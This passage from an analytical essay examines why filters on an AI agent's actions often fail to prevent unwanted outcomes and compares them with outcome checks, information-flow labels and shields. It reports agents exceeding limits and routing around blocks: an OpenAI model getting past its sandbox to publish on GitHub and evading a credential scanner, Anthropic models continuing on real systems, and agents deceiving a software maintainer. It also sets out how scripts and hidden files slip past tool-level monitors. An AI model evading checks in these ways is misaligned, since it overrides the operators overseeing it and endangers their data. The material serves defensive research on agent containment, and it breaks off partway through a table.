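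One commenter was hopeful because image-recognition networks tend to learn simple functions that generalize, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only if the intended rule is the simpler one. When people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" explains the reward more simply than anything they had in mind. A third objected that real programmers write broader patches than Armstrong's, and the reply was that Armstrong had chosen his as illustrations. In a later comment that is evidently his, Armstrong says he doesn't really agree with the post any more, but he doesn't say which part he has given up.

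An agent that receives refusals has the same difficulty as the robot. If a filter refuses the storage agent's delete call without explanation, the agent can't tell whether customer records must stay, the tool is faulty, or a rule forbids only that tool. After the filter has refused three different ways to remove records, a rule about the records becomes the most likely explanation. But by then the operators have had to identify all three ways themselves, and the agent's learning was supposed to save them that work.

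### Routes and cuts

Yudkowsky's argument is about what a searching system tends to do. Another question is what a filter must block to prevent an outcome no matter what the agent does.

Draw every state of the system as a point, and every action the agent can take in that state as an arrow to the state it produces. Assume for simplicity that each action has only one result. Let s₀ be the present state and B the set of states that contain the unwanted outcome. A route to B is then a chain of arrows from s₀ to some state in B, and a filter removes some of the arrows. It prevents the outcome if and only if

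every route from s₀ to B contains at least one blocked step

The filter stops the agent from reaching B if every route there contains a blocked step. Mathematicians call such a set of blocked steps a *cut*. Without a cut, the agent can still reach B by a route that has no blocked step.

Karl Menger proved in 1927 what is now called Menger's theorem. In a finite network, the fewest steps that must be blocked to close every route to an outcome equals the largest number of routes that share no steps with one another. If five routes share no steps, each needs its own block, so fewer than five blocks can't close them all. Five well-chosen blocks are always enough if there is no set of six such routes. *Menger's Theorem* (Dittmann, 2017) gives a computer-checked proof for networks whose arrows have a direction, as actions do. The proof counts shared states instead of shared steps, but the version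 for steps follows if one redraws the network with a point for every step.

The theorem also implies that if every two routes to an outcome share a step, then all of the routes share one step. That step is a chokepoint, and blocking it is enough to prevent the outcome.

Suppose the shop's agent could lose the customer records in three ways. It could delete them with the database tool, rebuild the customer table without the old records, or shorten the retention setting in the hosting account, which controls how long the system keeps data before erasing them. Suppose also that deleting and rebuilding both require a special database permission that the agent would first have to obtain, while it already has access to the hosting account. At most two of the routes then have no steps in common, and two blocks are enough, one on obtaining the permission and one on changing the retention setting.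 If the agent already holds the permission when it starts work, all three routes are separate, and the filter has to block three steps.

A step in this argument is an action taken in one state, but a practical rule usually blocks an action in every state, so one rule can remove many steps at once. However, the equality in Menger's theorem doesn't hold for rules. Suppose one route uses the database tool and then the file tool, a second uses the file tool and then the hosting account, and a third uses the hosting account and then the database tool. Any two of these routes share a tool, but banning any single tool leaves one route open, so closing all three takes two bans.

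The smallest cut may not be the best one either. Suppose that withholding the database permission would stop 40 legitimate maintenance jobs a month, while refusing the delete call would stop 12 and refusing to rebuild the table would stop 3. Blocking both operations would stop only 15 jobs, so it is the better choice even though it takes two rules instead of one. The max-flow min-cut theorem, a generalization of Menger's theorem, covers this case, in which each step has a weight and the best cut is the one with the lowest total weight.

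In practice, nobody can draw the whole network for a working server, because it has too many states and an agent that can write programs can add new arrows as it works. The theorem shows that the number of separate routes determines how much a filter must block, but not what those routes are.

### How one block changes the agent's choice

A filter that leaves a route open may still prevent the outcome if the agent prefers to do something else. Invented scores for the storage task show when this happens:

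| Plan | Score | Removes customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the records with the database tool | 10 | Yes |
| Rebuild the table without the old records | 9.8 | Yes |
| Shorten the retention setting | 9.5 | Yes |
| Compress the logs | 7 | No |
| Stop and leave the disk full | 0 | No |

Without limits, the agent deletes the records. If the operators block the delete call, it rebuilds the table, and its score falls by only 0.2. If they block that too, it shortens the retention setting. It compresses the logs only after a third block. If the operators discover each plan by its effects, they will have lost data three times by then. Reviewing plans before the agent carries them out prevents these losses, but only if the operators recognize all three plans as harmful.

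Now suppose the operators instead impose a single condition on the outcome, which is that no customer record may disappear without approval. All three harmful plans violate it, so the agent's best remaining plan is to compress the logs. The operators don't need to know that the table can be rebuilt or that the hosting account has a retention setting. As before, though, the condition protects only those records.

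The harmful plans score almost the same because they free the same space and differ only in effort. Write V for the value of an outcome to the task and c for the effort of a route to it, so that

score = V − c

With V = 10, the three routes have efforts of 0, .2 and .5. Blocking a route doesn't change V, so the agent switches to the open route that takes the least effort. It gives up the outcome only when that effort exceeds 3, because the score then falls below the 7 it gets for compressing the logs. So the filter doesn't always have to close every route. If the only open route were persuading the hosting company's support staff to erase the records, at an effort of 4, that plan would score 6, and the agent would compress the logs.

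This protection depends on the agent having a harmless alternative. If the operators had already compressed the logs, the agent would call support, which scores 6, rather than stop, which scores 0. A penalty for losing records must also be large enough. A penalty of 2 leaves the delete plan at 8, still ahead of compression, while any penalty above 3 puts compression first. Banning the outcome outright avoids the need to choose a penalty size.

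Real agents don't report such scores, and a language model may not rank its options consistently between attempts. It may never find the retention setting, or it may find compression first. The table describes an agent that finds every plan and compares them correctly. A single block achieves less as an agent gets closer to that.

### The chance of foreseeing every route

A deny list can match the outcome condition in the example if its authors think of all three harmful plans. With more routes, this becomes unlikely even for careful people. Suppose 20 routes lead to an outcome, and the designers foresee each one with probability .95, independently of the others. The probability that they cover all of them is

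.95²⁰ ≈ .36

On average, they miss one of the 20 routes. To have a 95 percent chance of covering them all, they would need about a 99.7 percent chance of foreseeing each one.

Independence is a strong assumption here. A designer who remembers that the hosting account can erase data will probably think of several ways it can do so, while one who forgets the account will miss them all, so misses come in clusters. The average number of missed routes is still one, but the chance of missing none is higher than .36. If the designers always foresee either all 20 routes or none, the chance of missing none is .95, and every route is open in the other 5 percent of cases. Dependence can also lower the chance. If the designers only ever have time for 19 routes, and each route is equally likely to be the one left out, they still foresee each route with probability .95 but never cover all 20.

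These are the probabilities that the list is complete. The records may survive even if it isn't, because an agent may fail to find the one open route or may finish the task some other way first. But designers don't know that there are 20 routes, and adding a tool may make a complete list incomplete.

They also need detailed knowledge of the system they are protecting. Zheng and colleagues collected instructions from software projects and found 1,127 that a check on files or system events could in principle enforce. Only 26.4 percent of these spelled out the commands, files and patterns they applied to. For 64.2 percent, enforcement depended on facts about the project, such as which folders contain the "upstream source code" that nobody may modify, and for 9.4 percent it depended on facts about the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. Somebody has to fill in these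 details before a filter can apply the rule, and may leave out a folder or a command.

### When a filter on actions is enough

An action filter can completely prevent an outcome when a computer can check every possible sequence of actions. In tic-tac-toe, players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can check every game and confirm which outcomes forbidding a square prevents. An agent with a few fixed functions, each with a short list of inputs, may be almost as simple to check.

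An agent with few tools can still have many routes to the same outcome. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a test environment where the agent can act only through five tools, which read email, send email, read files, write files and run database commands. The test assumes that the tools work correctly, and the defence can apply any logic between a proposed call and its execution, a point the paper calls the chokepoint. Because the agent writes the database commands itself, that one tool allows an enormous number of possible actions. A filter that refuses every call to the tool keeps the agent from changing the database, but one that refuses only certain destructive commands can miss others that its author didn't think of.

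Designers don't have to search the whole domain if they use an allow list of sufficiently narrow actions. Let S again be the set of safe states, and f the function that gives the next state from the current state s, the action a and the uncontrolled factors ξ. If

f(s, a, ξ) ∈ S for every s in S, every permitted a and every possible ξ

then no combination of permitted actions can take the system out of S. It starts in a safe state, the agent's first action leaves it in a safe state, the next action begins from there, and so on for as long as the agent works. The number of possible routes no longer matters, because the designers check each action once instead of each sequence.

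A tool that can only remove expired shopping baskets passes this test for customer records. Tools that can run any database command or delete whole tables fail it. Leaving the table-deletion tool off the list of permitted actions will cause false blocks when the table is only a scratch copy. The designers also have to be right about what each permitted action does, including any database trigger it sets off.

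Yudkowsky similarly concludes that AI systems in general should choose from conservative categories of approved strategies, rather than from all conceivable strategies minus a list of exclusions. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a version of this advice for computer security in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their design principles, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Another, complete mediation, is the requirement discussed earlier in Schneider's work, that every access to every object be checked for authority.

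Complete mediation turns a required credential into a chokepoint. Suppose nobody can remove a customer record without a key, and an approval service issues each key for a single removal. Whether the agent plans to delete the record, rebuild the table or change a setting, it must request a key, and the service can refuse without knowing the rest of the plan. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly define a *capability* as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. They also describe the *protected subsystem*, a set of procedures with exclusive access to certain data, which other programs can call only at designated entry points. Designers could create a chokepoint by putting the shop's records inside such a subsystem, instead of having to look for an existing one.

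A credential works this way only if every operation that can remove a record requires it. The agent also must not already have the credential or be able to find a copy, as PocketOS's founder says the agent there did. The credential has to be narrow, too. If the key for removing records can also add orders, the approval service must either block the shop's ordinary work or allow removals as well.

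Few systems fully meet the first of these requirements. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces a 1975 warning that even in systems built with security as an important aim, flaws in design and implementation "provide paths that circumvent the intended access constraints". In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that some of the principles had become standard practice, including least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs), but that complete mediation (checking every access) had "failed to thrive". The five action paths that Toyoda and colleagues found outside every control above the kernel suggest that agents haven't made complete mediation easier.

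### Detection by route in the ActPlane test

Zheng and colleagues measured how much the detection of a forbidden effect depends on the route to it. They took 38 rules from their collection, 20 that software can check from a single event and 18 that depend on the order of events or the flow of data. For each rule, a coding agent produced five *traces*, which are sequences of realistic work in a real software project. The agent saw the rule but none of the enforcement systems. Two of its five traces complied with the rule, though they came close to breaking it or resembled a violation. The other three broke it:

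- a *direct* trace produced the forbidden effect through a tool call;
- a *script* trace first wrote a program and later ran it to produce the effect;
- a *hidden* trace put the effect in a supporting file behind an entry point that looked harmless.

This gave 190 traces, of which 114 were violations. Zheng and colleagues replayed them under several enforcement systems. Three worked on tool calls. One used a language model to judge each call, one matched the text of calls against patterns, and one, FIDES, tracked the flow of information between calls. These three detected 34 to 40 percent of the violations, while ActPlane, which applies its rules in the operating system's kernel, detected 77.2 percent.

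The systems performed about equally well on direct violations. Nearly all of the difference came from violations hidden in indirect routes, where the performance of the three tool-level systems fell to nearly zero because the forbidden effect occurred inside a program that a harmless-looking call had started.

ActPlane does better on these routes because it tracks what has influenced each process, file and network connection. It attaches labels to them and passes the labels on when one process starts another or when a process reads or writes a file. A process that reads a file of secret keys acquires that file's label. If the process later tries to connect to an outside address, a rule against labelled connections can block it, whatever the original tool call looked like. By default, ActPlane never removes labels, so over a long session they can spread until it restricts objects unrelated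 to the secret. A ban on sending after reading produces the same kind of false block.

ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 compliant traces, compared with 24 to 28 for the three tool-level systems. A language model classified these outcomes, taking into account what the agent did afterwards, so the figures don't measure the rules alone. A separate model had translated the projects' written instructions into rules for ActPlane, the pattern matcher and FIDES. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of ActPlane's 18 errors to rules that were too broad, and say rules that were too narrow caused misses. Working in the kernel therefore didn't remove the problem of deciding in advance which events a rule should cover.

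After the main test, Zheng and colleagues showed the translating model what had happened in the 28 violation traces that ActPlane had failed to resolve, and let it revise each rule once. Detection rose to 94.7 percent. But they reran the same traces, so the result shows only that a revised rule can catch the route that prompted the revision. Yudkowsky's argument is about routes that nobody has recorded, and the rerun didn't test those.

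The size of ActPlane's lead also depends on the benchmark, which Zheng and colleagues designed to test indirect routes because they thought existing benchmarks neglected them. Those routes make up two thirds of the violations, so the gap would be much smaller where agents mostly break rules through plain tool calls. The violations were also in the traces from the start, so the test measures whether a system detects a given route, not how often an agent finds one after a refusal. The ranking, with ActPlane first, held when they repeated the test with a second model.

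ActPlane's rules on commands don't match a different program that does the same work. A second test found more open routes. It used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that can't be completed without an unsafe side effect, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. A model read each task description and wrote rules for ActPlane before the agent began. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation before it was complete in 78 of these (74 percent). It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it.

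In the other 28 unsafe tasks, the agent completed the harmful action without triggering any rule. In some, the harm was in a chat message or in text the agent wrote to a file, and ActPlane inspects neither. In others, the agent uploaded a file to a separate service or changed a database inside one. Zheng and colleagues report that the rules for these cases named the right target, but the agent reached the same effect through a path that ActPlane's kernel sensors didn't observe. To detect actions on that path, they would have to extend ActPlane to read the protocols those services use.

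## What agents do after a block

When a filter refuses the shop agent's delete call, the agent takes the refusal into account when choosing its next action. It might report that the disk is still full, ask the operators which records they can spare, compress the logs, or shorten the retention setting. The filter's decision is the same in each case, but the customer records disappear only if the agent shortens the retention setting.

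Recordings of earlier work can't show which of these the agent will do, because the calls that a new filter would block went through at the time. Suppose the operators run a month of the agent's logs through such a filter, and it flags every call that removed customer records. They can't assume that each flagged call is a loss prevented, since the agent might have tried to remove the records another way after a refusal.

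### Two systems that differ only after a refusal

Ray proves that collecting more recordings doesn't solve this problem. The proof compares two invented systems, A and B, in which an agent makes two proposals. The first breaks the policy with probability q. If it isn't blocked, the second is always harmless in both systems, so recordings made without a filter look the same. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its error rates are also the same. The systems differ only when the filter blocks the first proposal. The second is then harmless in A, but in B it is a new violation with probability p.

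Suppose the filter may not let any violation through. The scores don't help it, so it has to block the first proposal in both systems. It can then allow the second one in A but has to block it in B. Ray measures the cost as the expected number of permitted proposals that the filter blocks:

cost in A = 1 − q

cost in B = (1 − q) + (1 − p)

With q = .2 and p = .3, the costs are .8 and 1.5. The recordings and scores are identical for the two systems, so nobody could have predicted the difference from them. A perfect judge would remove the difference, since the filter would never block anything permitted, but the judges in Ray's experiments were far from perfect. If an agent reliably stops at the first refusal, operators may still be able to predict the filter's performance quite well from recordings. But they need to know that the agent does this, and they can't learn it from unfiltered recordings.

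A filter that remembers what it blocked can use the agent's response to the refusal. In another of Ray's invented examples, the judge gives 40 percent of first proposals a high score, and 80 percent of those are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20 percent of those are violations. After a block, the agent makes one more proposal, which always gets the low score. That second proposal is a violation 60 percent of the time if the blocked one had a high score, but only 2 percent of the time if it had a low score. Ray allows violations to get through in at most 5 percent of episodes. Under that limit, the best filter that remembers the first score blocks an average of 0.551 permitted proposals per episode. The average is 0.863 for the best filter that uses only the current score and whether the proposal is the first or second, and 1.137 for the best filter that applies one fixed threshold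 throughout.

Ray also derives a general rule for when such a filter should block:

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Here p is the probability that the proposal is a violation, λ is the penalty for letting a violation through, and w is the penalty for blocking something permitted. Γ is the expected penalty over the rest of the episode after a block, minus the expected penalty after the filter allows the proposal. If a refusal doesn't affect what follows, Γ is zero and the filter only has to compare p with a threshold. If refusals tend to lead to worse proposals, Γ is positive, and the filter should need stronger evidence before it blocks. To apply the rule, somebody has to estimate Γ by watching the agent respond to real refusals.

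### Reruns with a working agent

Ray did this with the open model Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) acting as an agent on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The benchmark includes hostile instructions, an attack known as *prompt injection*, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried them out. This time the judges scored each tool call before it ran. Ray ran 949 episodes without a filter and 949 with each of two filters, which used different judges and thresholds.

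| Filter | Share of calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | .254 |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, threshold .7 | 12% | 30 of 949 | .243 |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, threshold .5 | 78% | 4 of 949 | .180 |

The filter with the smaller judge prevented most of the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The harm was clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded in any of the 560 episodes even without a filter. This filter blocked 85 percent of the calls in those tasks, and task success fell from .264 to .163. The filter with the larger judge interfered much less, but its reduction in attacks was small enough to be due to chance (p = .09).

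Ray also tried Gemma-2-9B, which no other judge had reliably beaten on the static AgentDojo strings. It didn't significantly reduce successful attacks on the banking or Slack tasks at any of three thresholds. Its strictest setting blocked 35 percent of banking calls but lowered successful attacks only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes, while task success fell from .41 to .33. The thresholds differed, so this isn't a fair comparison between judges, but a good ranking on recorded strings didn't guarantee a useful filter.

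In a separate rerun, Ray looked for attacks that succeeded only when a filter was present. Ray ran each of the 389 banking, Slack and travel tasks with and without a filter, keeping the hostile goal the same. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the filter and 22 only with it, so the outcome changed in 51 pairs but the number of successful attacks fell by only 7. Ray's explanation is that blocking one flagged action can shift the agent's later work into a different attack.

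Some of these changes may have happened by chance. Ray used settings meant to make the models' output repeatable, but without a filter, the same 389 tasks produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second. At least seven outcomes therefore changed without a filter, more than the five attacks attributed to the smaller judge's filter. Running the unfiltered agent twice and comparing the results pair by pair would show how many changes to expect by chance.

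The agent in these tests was also following an attacker's text rather than looking for its own way to finish a legitimate task. Ray notes that a small local model completes fewer tasks than a frontier agent and is less susceptible to injection. The reruns are evidence that a filter's effect has to be measured with the agent running, but they provide little information about how often a more capable agent would route around a refusal.

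### Refusals with and without a reason

The information in a refusal can make a large difference to what an agent does next. ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues' system, returns a message explaining which rule the agent broke and often what to do instead. For instance, a coding agent that tries to save its changes to a project's history might learn that it must run the tests first. Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with a version that uses the same enforcement engine but returns only a generic denial.

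After each of the 114 violation traces was replayed, the tested agent, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, could continue for up to five tool steps. A language model then judged whether the agent had returned to compliance. It had done so after 97.7 percent of detected violations (about 86 of 88) when the refusal gave a reason, compared with 31.4 percent (about 27 of 86) when it didn't. The two versions detected nearly the same number of violations, so the difference came from what the agent did after the refusal.

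The messages in this comparison may have done more than explain refusals. In the researchers' wider collection of rules, 66 percent of the clauses only notify the agent, without blocking anything. If many of the 38 rules in the test were like this, removing their messages would have left them with little effect. That might also explain why wrongful interventions fell from 18 to 1 in the version without reasons. Alternatively, the agent may have obeyed clear explanations even when the rule was mistaken. Either way, the test supports giving reasons, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a reason to a firm block.

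In tests that the AI security lab Irregular published in November 2026, agents with limited safeguards got past a warning in 107 of 120 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*.

The two settings have little in common. ActPlane's messages identified the rule, and complying often took only an extra step, such as running the tests. Irregular's agents received a bare notice, and nobody had told them beforehand that the information was off-limits. They could also continue for up to 1,000 tool calls. Agents in the ActPlane test had five steps, so one that complied at first had little time to change course. Irregular also deliberately chose a setting in which the models' own refusals do little to limit them, as organizations do for security testing.

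Irregular's agents may have continued because they did not know what the notice was meant to protect, because they understood it but had no permitted route that was as easy, or because their training and access settings left them inclined to continue regardless. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving one agent the same tasks repeatedly and changing a single condition each time: whether the refusal gives a reason, whether a permitted way to finish exists, or how many steps remain. If giving a reason made the agent comply even when that meant failing the task, missing information would be the likely cause. If compliance fell sharply once no permitted route remained, the agent had probably been taking the easiest route available, and its good behaviour in a test like ActPlane's would be a poor guide to harder cases.

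In a test called Siren, Anthropic gives its Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models accessed, tried to access or looked at things outside the sandbox 21 to 32 percent of the time, though they rarely misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate dropped to about 2 percent or less.

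This is good evidence that many agents exceed a limit because they haven't been told where it is. It doesn't show how they respond to a refusal, because the models received the rules before starting work and the weakened sandboxes left a way out. Missing information can't explain the remaining cases, in which the models had the rules and exceeded the limits anyway. Training seems to matter too. ETV Bharat reports a rate of 25.8 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.6 to 1.6 percent for newer models, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to extra training against breaking rules during autonomous work.

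### Developers' accounts of agents that continued

Some of the clearest reports of agents continuing after a block come from the companies that built them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's internal use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a sandbox restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

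In one case, the model had improved on a public benchmark for training small language models. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal channel for the task, but the benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit results on GitHub, which is public. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent about an hour getting past the sandbox, and published its submission. Earlier models had given up on getting past the sandbox. The conflicting instructions gave this model an ordinary reason to attempt the blocked action, and it succeeded because it kept trying.

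In another case, a scanner blocked the model's request because it contained a credential, and the model then found a way to use the credential without the scanner detecting it. The model said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. It therefore can't have mistaken the block for a faulty tool, though a clearer refusal might still have changed what it did.

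OpenAI paused access to the model and changed both the model and the controls. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained this model to do better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a limit, and can pause the work and alert the user. In replays of a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no rates. The monitor is still an action filter, though it uses a model to judge actions in the context of the whole session, so an agent that continues after a pause may respond to it as it would to other blocks.

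In Anthropic's published incidents, nothing enforced the limit that the models crossed, so they weren't routing around a block. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents across six runs. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models responded differently to evidence that they had left the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 also noticed, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

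Most of the 141,006 runs never put a model in such a situation, so the six runs don't give the rate at which models continue when they are in one. In a separate assessment, Anthropic says that the models never departed from their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop the task. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. That reasoning applies less well to OpenAI's benchmark case, because publishing a result is ordinary work. Both companies chose what to publish about their own systems, so their accounts establish that agents sometimes continue past a limit but not how often.

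### Searching without maximizing

Yudkowsky's argument assumes an agent that maximizes something. Trained language models may not, in which case one could expect them to give up when refused instead of searching for another route. Some evidence supports this view, since OpenAI's earlier models did stop, and the agent in the ActPlane test usually complied once it had a reason.

But an agent can route around a filter without maximizing anything, as long as it keeps trying. Suppose that after each refusal it tries again with probability r and otherwise stops. Each new attempt reaches the prevented outcome with probability u, and the filter refuses it otherwise. The probability that the agent eventually reaches the outcome is

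ru / (1 − r(1 − u))

If each new attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting past the filter, an agent that tries again after half of its refusals reaches the blocked outcome in about 9 percent of cases. One that tries again after 95 percent of them reaches it in about 66 percent. Neither agent compares its options or prefers the one closest to what the filter refused. Both figures would be lower if the agent could find a permitted way to finish first. The calculation also assumes that the agent learns nothing from refusals. If each refusal helps it guess what the filter blocks, its chance of getting past rises with each attempt.

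This kind of persistence doesn't require a goal beyond the task either. Training on long tasks rewards a model for continuing when something fails, and a refusal can look to the agent much like any other failure. The model in OpenAI's benchmark case needed only about an hour.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported similar behaviour from agents running on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. During a cybersecurity test, according to Help Net Security, agents tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and the institute called the deception "a by-product of pursuing the task". The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, so the case is weak evidence about products in normal use. It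 is better evidence that a model can come to use a method nobody planned just by working on an assigned task.

The objection still limits how far Yudkowsky's argument applies, because an incomplete filter can work well on an agent that gives up early. But the filter's success then depends on r and u, which are partly properties of the model. If the operators switch to a model trained for longer tasks, the same filter may start to fail.

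## How an outcome check decides

An agent that keeps trying gains nothing from a new route if an outcome check covers the outcome and decides before the effect commits. A state without the customer records fails the same test however the agent produced it. In the formula for an agent that tries again after refusals, u is then zero, and so is the chance of reaching the outcome, however rarely the agent gives up. To decide, the check can read the present state, compare it with an earlier one, track where information has gone, or predict a state that doesn't exist yet.

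### Invariants

An invariant check takes one state, evaluates a condition on it and accepts or rejects it. For the shop, the condition might be that the number of customer records never falls. Let n(s) be the number of records in state s and n₀ the number when the agent starts work. The check accepts s if

n(s) ≥ n₀

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) write conditions of this kind as AG ¬unsafe. G means the system must never be in an unsafe state, and A means this must hold for every possible course of events. People who know the system define which states are unsafe.

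A condition on a single state can't directly express a rule about timing. In the water tank example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), "the level never falls below one litre" is an invariant, but "an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds" isn't, because an open valve doesn't show when it opened. Designers can turn such a rule into an invariant by adding a timer to the state, as Wang and colleagues do for traffic rules. When a light turns green and the road is clear, a ten-second countdown starts. If it runs out before the car moves off, the system enters a violation state, which the invariant forbids.

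For the storage agent, checking the record count catches two of the three routes considered earlier, because deleting the records and rebuilding the table without them both lower the count. The check would also catch a route nobody had thought of, such as replacing the database with an older, smaller copy. But it doesn't catch a shortened retention setting right away, because the count stays the same until the hosting company erases a record.

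A count is also a crude condition. If 50 customers sign up while the agent deletes 40 old records, the total rises by 10 and the check accepts the result. A better condition identifies the records. Let K(s) be the set of customer numbers in state s, K₀ the set at the start, and R the removals that somebody has approved. The condition is then

K₀ \ R ⊆ K(s)

The check now detects missing customers even when new ones have been added, and the shop can erase a customer's data on request without causing a false block. The check still accepts a record whose address the agent has blanked, because it tests only the customer numbers.

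### Comparing the state before and after

A comparison can cover changes of every kind. It takes a snapshot s from before the agent's work, a snapshot s′ from afterwards, and a list P of permitted changes. Software computes Δ(s, s′), the set of everything added, removed or altered between the two. It can also take a list Q of changes that the task requires. It accepts the result if

Q ⊆ Δ(s, s′) ⊆ P

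so that all the required changes are present and every change is a permitted one. Suppose the operators permit the removal of expired shopping baskets and the compression of logs. The comparison finds 300 missing baskets, 12 smaller log files and one missing customer record. The customer record isn't on the list, so the check rejects the result. EffectMatch, the system that caught the unapproved notification in the invoice example, applies the strictest version, in which Q and P are the same.

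Benchmarks for agents use similar tests to grade finished tasks. AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including a shop, an email service and a payment service, and gives the agent 457 functions for using them. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training teams of small models, describes AppWorld's grader as checking the final state of the database against several handwritten assertions, so the grade doesn't depend on which functions the agent called. AppWorld's tests also check for collateral damage, meaning changes the task didn't call for. For example, an agent that pays back one friend should leave everyone else's balance alone. τ-Bench compares the final database with the one a correct solution would have produced, so both extra and missing changes count as failures.

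These evaluation tools grade an attempt in a simulation, where somebody has worked out the right answer beforehand. A business has no such answer for most of the tasks it gives an agent, so it usually can't write Q. It can often write P, though, because the operators may know what kinds of record a clean-up can touch without knowing which rows it should delete. P can also be used for enforcement, provided the comparison runs before the changes commit, for example on a staged copy.

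P works like an allow list, but for effects instead of requests. If the snapshots include the hosting account's settings, the shortened retention setting appears in Δ while all the records still exist. The check rejects this change because it isn't on the list, even if nobody foresaw what the setting does. Deleting the records and rebuilding the table both appear as missing records, so the check blocks all three routes. However, the check also causes more false blocks than the invariant. If a customer places an order during the clean-up, that order appears in Δ too, and the check will reject the agent's work unless P allows new orders or the software can identify who made each change.

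### Labels that follow information

Both tests can miss cases where the records stay in place but a copy ends up somewhere else. Suppose exported copies of customer records take up much of the shop's disk, and the agent moves them to an outside storage service. The database hasn't changed, and the operators may well have allowed the agent to remove old exports. Inspecting the uploaded file may not help either, because compression can make its contents unrecognizable.

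The information-flow labels that Zheng and colleagues use in ActPlane solve this by adding a record of influence to the state. Let L(x) be the set of labels on a process, file or network endpoint x. Whoever writes a rule declares a source, such as the folder of exports, and ActPlane attaches a label to everything that matches. The labels then spread as programs run:

| Operation | New set of labels |
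|---|---|
| Process p starts process q | L(q) ∪ L(p) for q |
| Process p reads file d | L(p) ∪ L(d) for p |
| Process p writes file d | L(d) ∪ L(p) for d |

ActPlane stores each set as 64 bits, so an update takes a single OR operation. At every operation it monitors, it compares the labels of the process and its target with the rules. If a rule matches, ActPlane blocks the operation, ends the process or sends the agent a message, as the rule specifies.

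In the example, a script reads the exports and takes on their label. It writes a compressed archive, which gets the label too. A separate upload program reads the archive, also gets the label, and tries to connect to the storage service. A rule that bars anything with this label from connecting to outside addresses blocks the connection. The result doesn't depend on how many programs handled the data or what the files are named.

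The rule still causes the false blocks described earlier, because a label shows only that information from the source *may* have reached an object.

A label can also mark the agent, and every process the agent starts inherits it. Zheng and colleagues took one rule of this kind from a real project. It blocks the agent and its processes from deleting files in a folder that gives direct access to the project's cloud storage, where deleting a file removes the original. In the shop, a similar rule could protect the customers' scanned contracts, which the record count doesn't cover. It would apply whether the agent called the file tool or wrote a script.

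However, labels don't prevent the loss of the database records by any of the three routes. The database server and the hosting company remove the data on those routes, and ActPlane doesn't observe individual rows inside the server or anything on the company's machines. Even if it did, labels would record only where information may have gone, not whether the original still exists.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

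A check that decides before an action runs, without trying it in a copy, can consult only the system's present state. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a control layer of this kind. The model proposes an action with its reasons, and the layer tests the proposal against a policy, using the system's true current state. Shutting down a server may be harmless if it is a spare and disastrous if it runs a critical database, and the layer can look up which it is. In He and Yu's test of their own prototype, the policy rules blocked 93 percent of unsafe proposals, and a test of whether the proposal fitted the stated reasons caught the rest. But the layer still checks the request, so it accounts for outcomes only as far as the policy's author has worked out what each action does in each state.

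A predictive check uses a model of the system to predict an action's outcome. The simplest version computes the next state and refuses the action if that state is bad. This fails if the harm becomes unavoidable before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so a check that detects the danger only when the next movement would take the car over is too late.

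Their solution is a kind of *shield*, a mechanism that roboticists put around learned controllers. Software computes the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's unsafe choices with safe ones.

### Backward induction in five states

Suppose that shortening the retention setting puts an automatic erasure of the older data, called a purge, in a queue, and that the hosting company never cancels it. The shop's system then has five states:

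| State | Actions and the states they lead to |
|---|---|
| 1. Disk full, records intact | Compress the logs → 2; shorten the setting → 3; delete the records → 5; rebuild the table without them → 5 |
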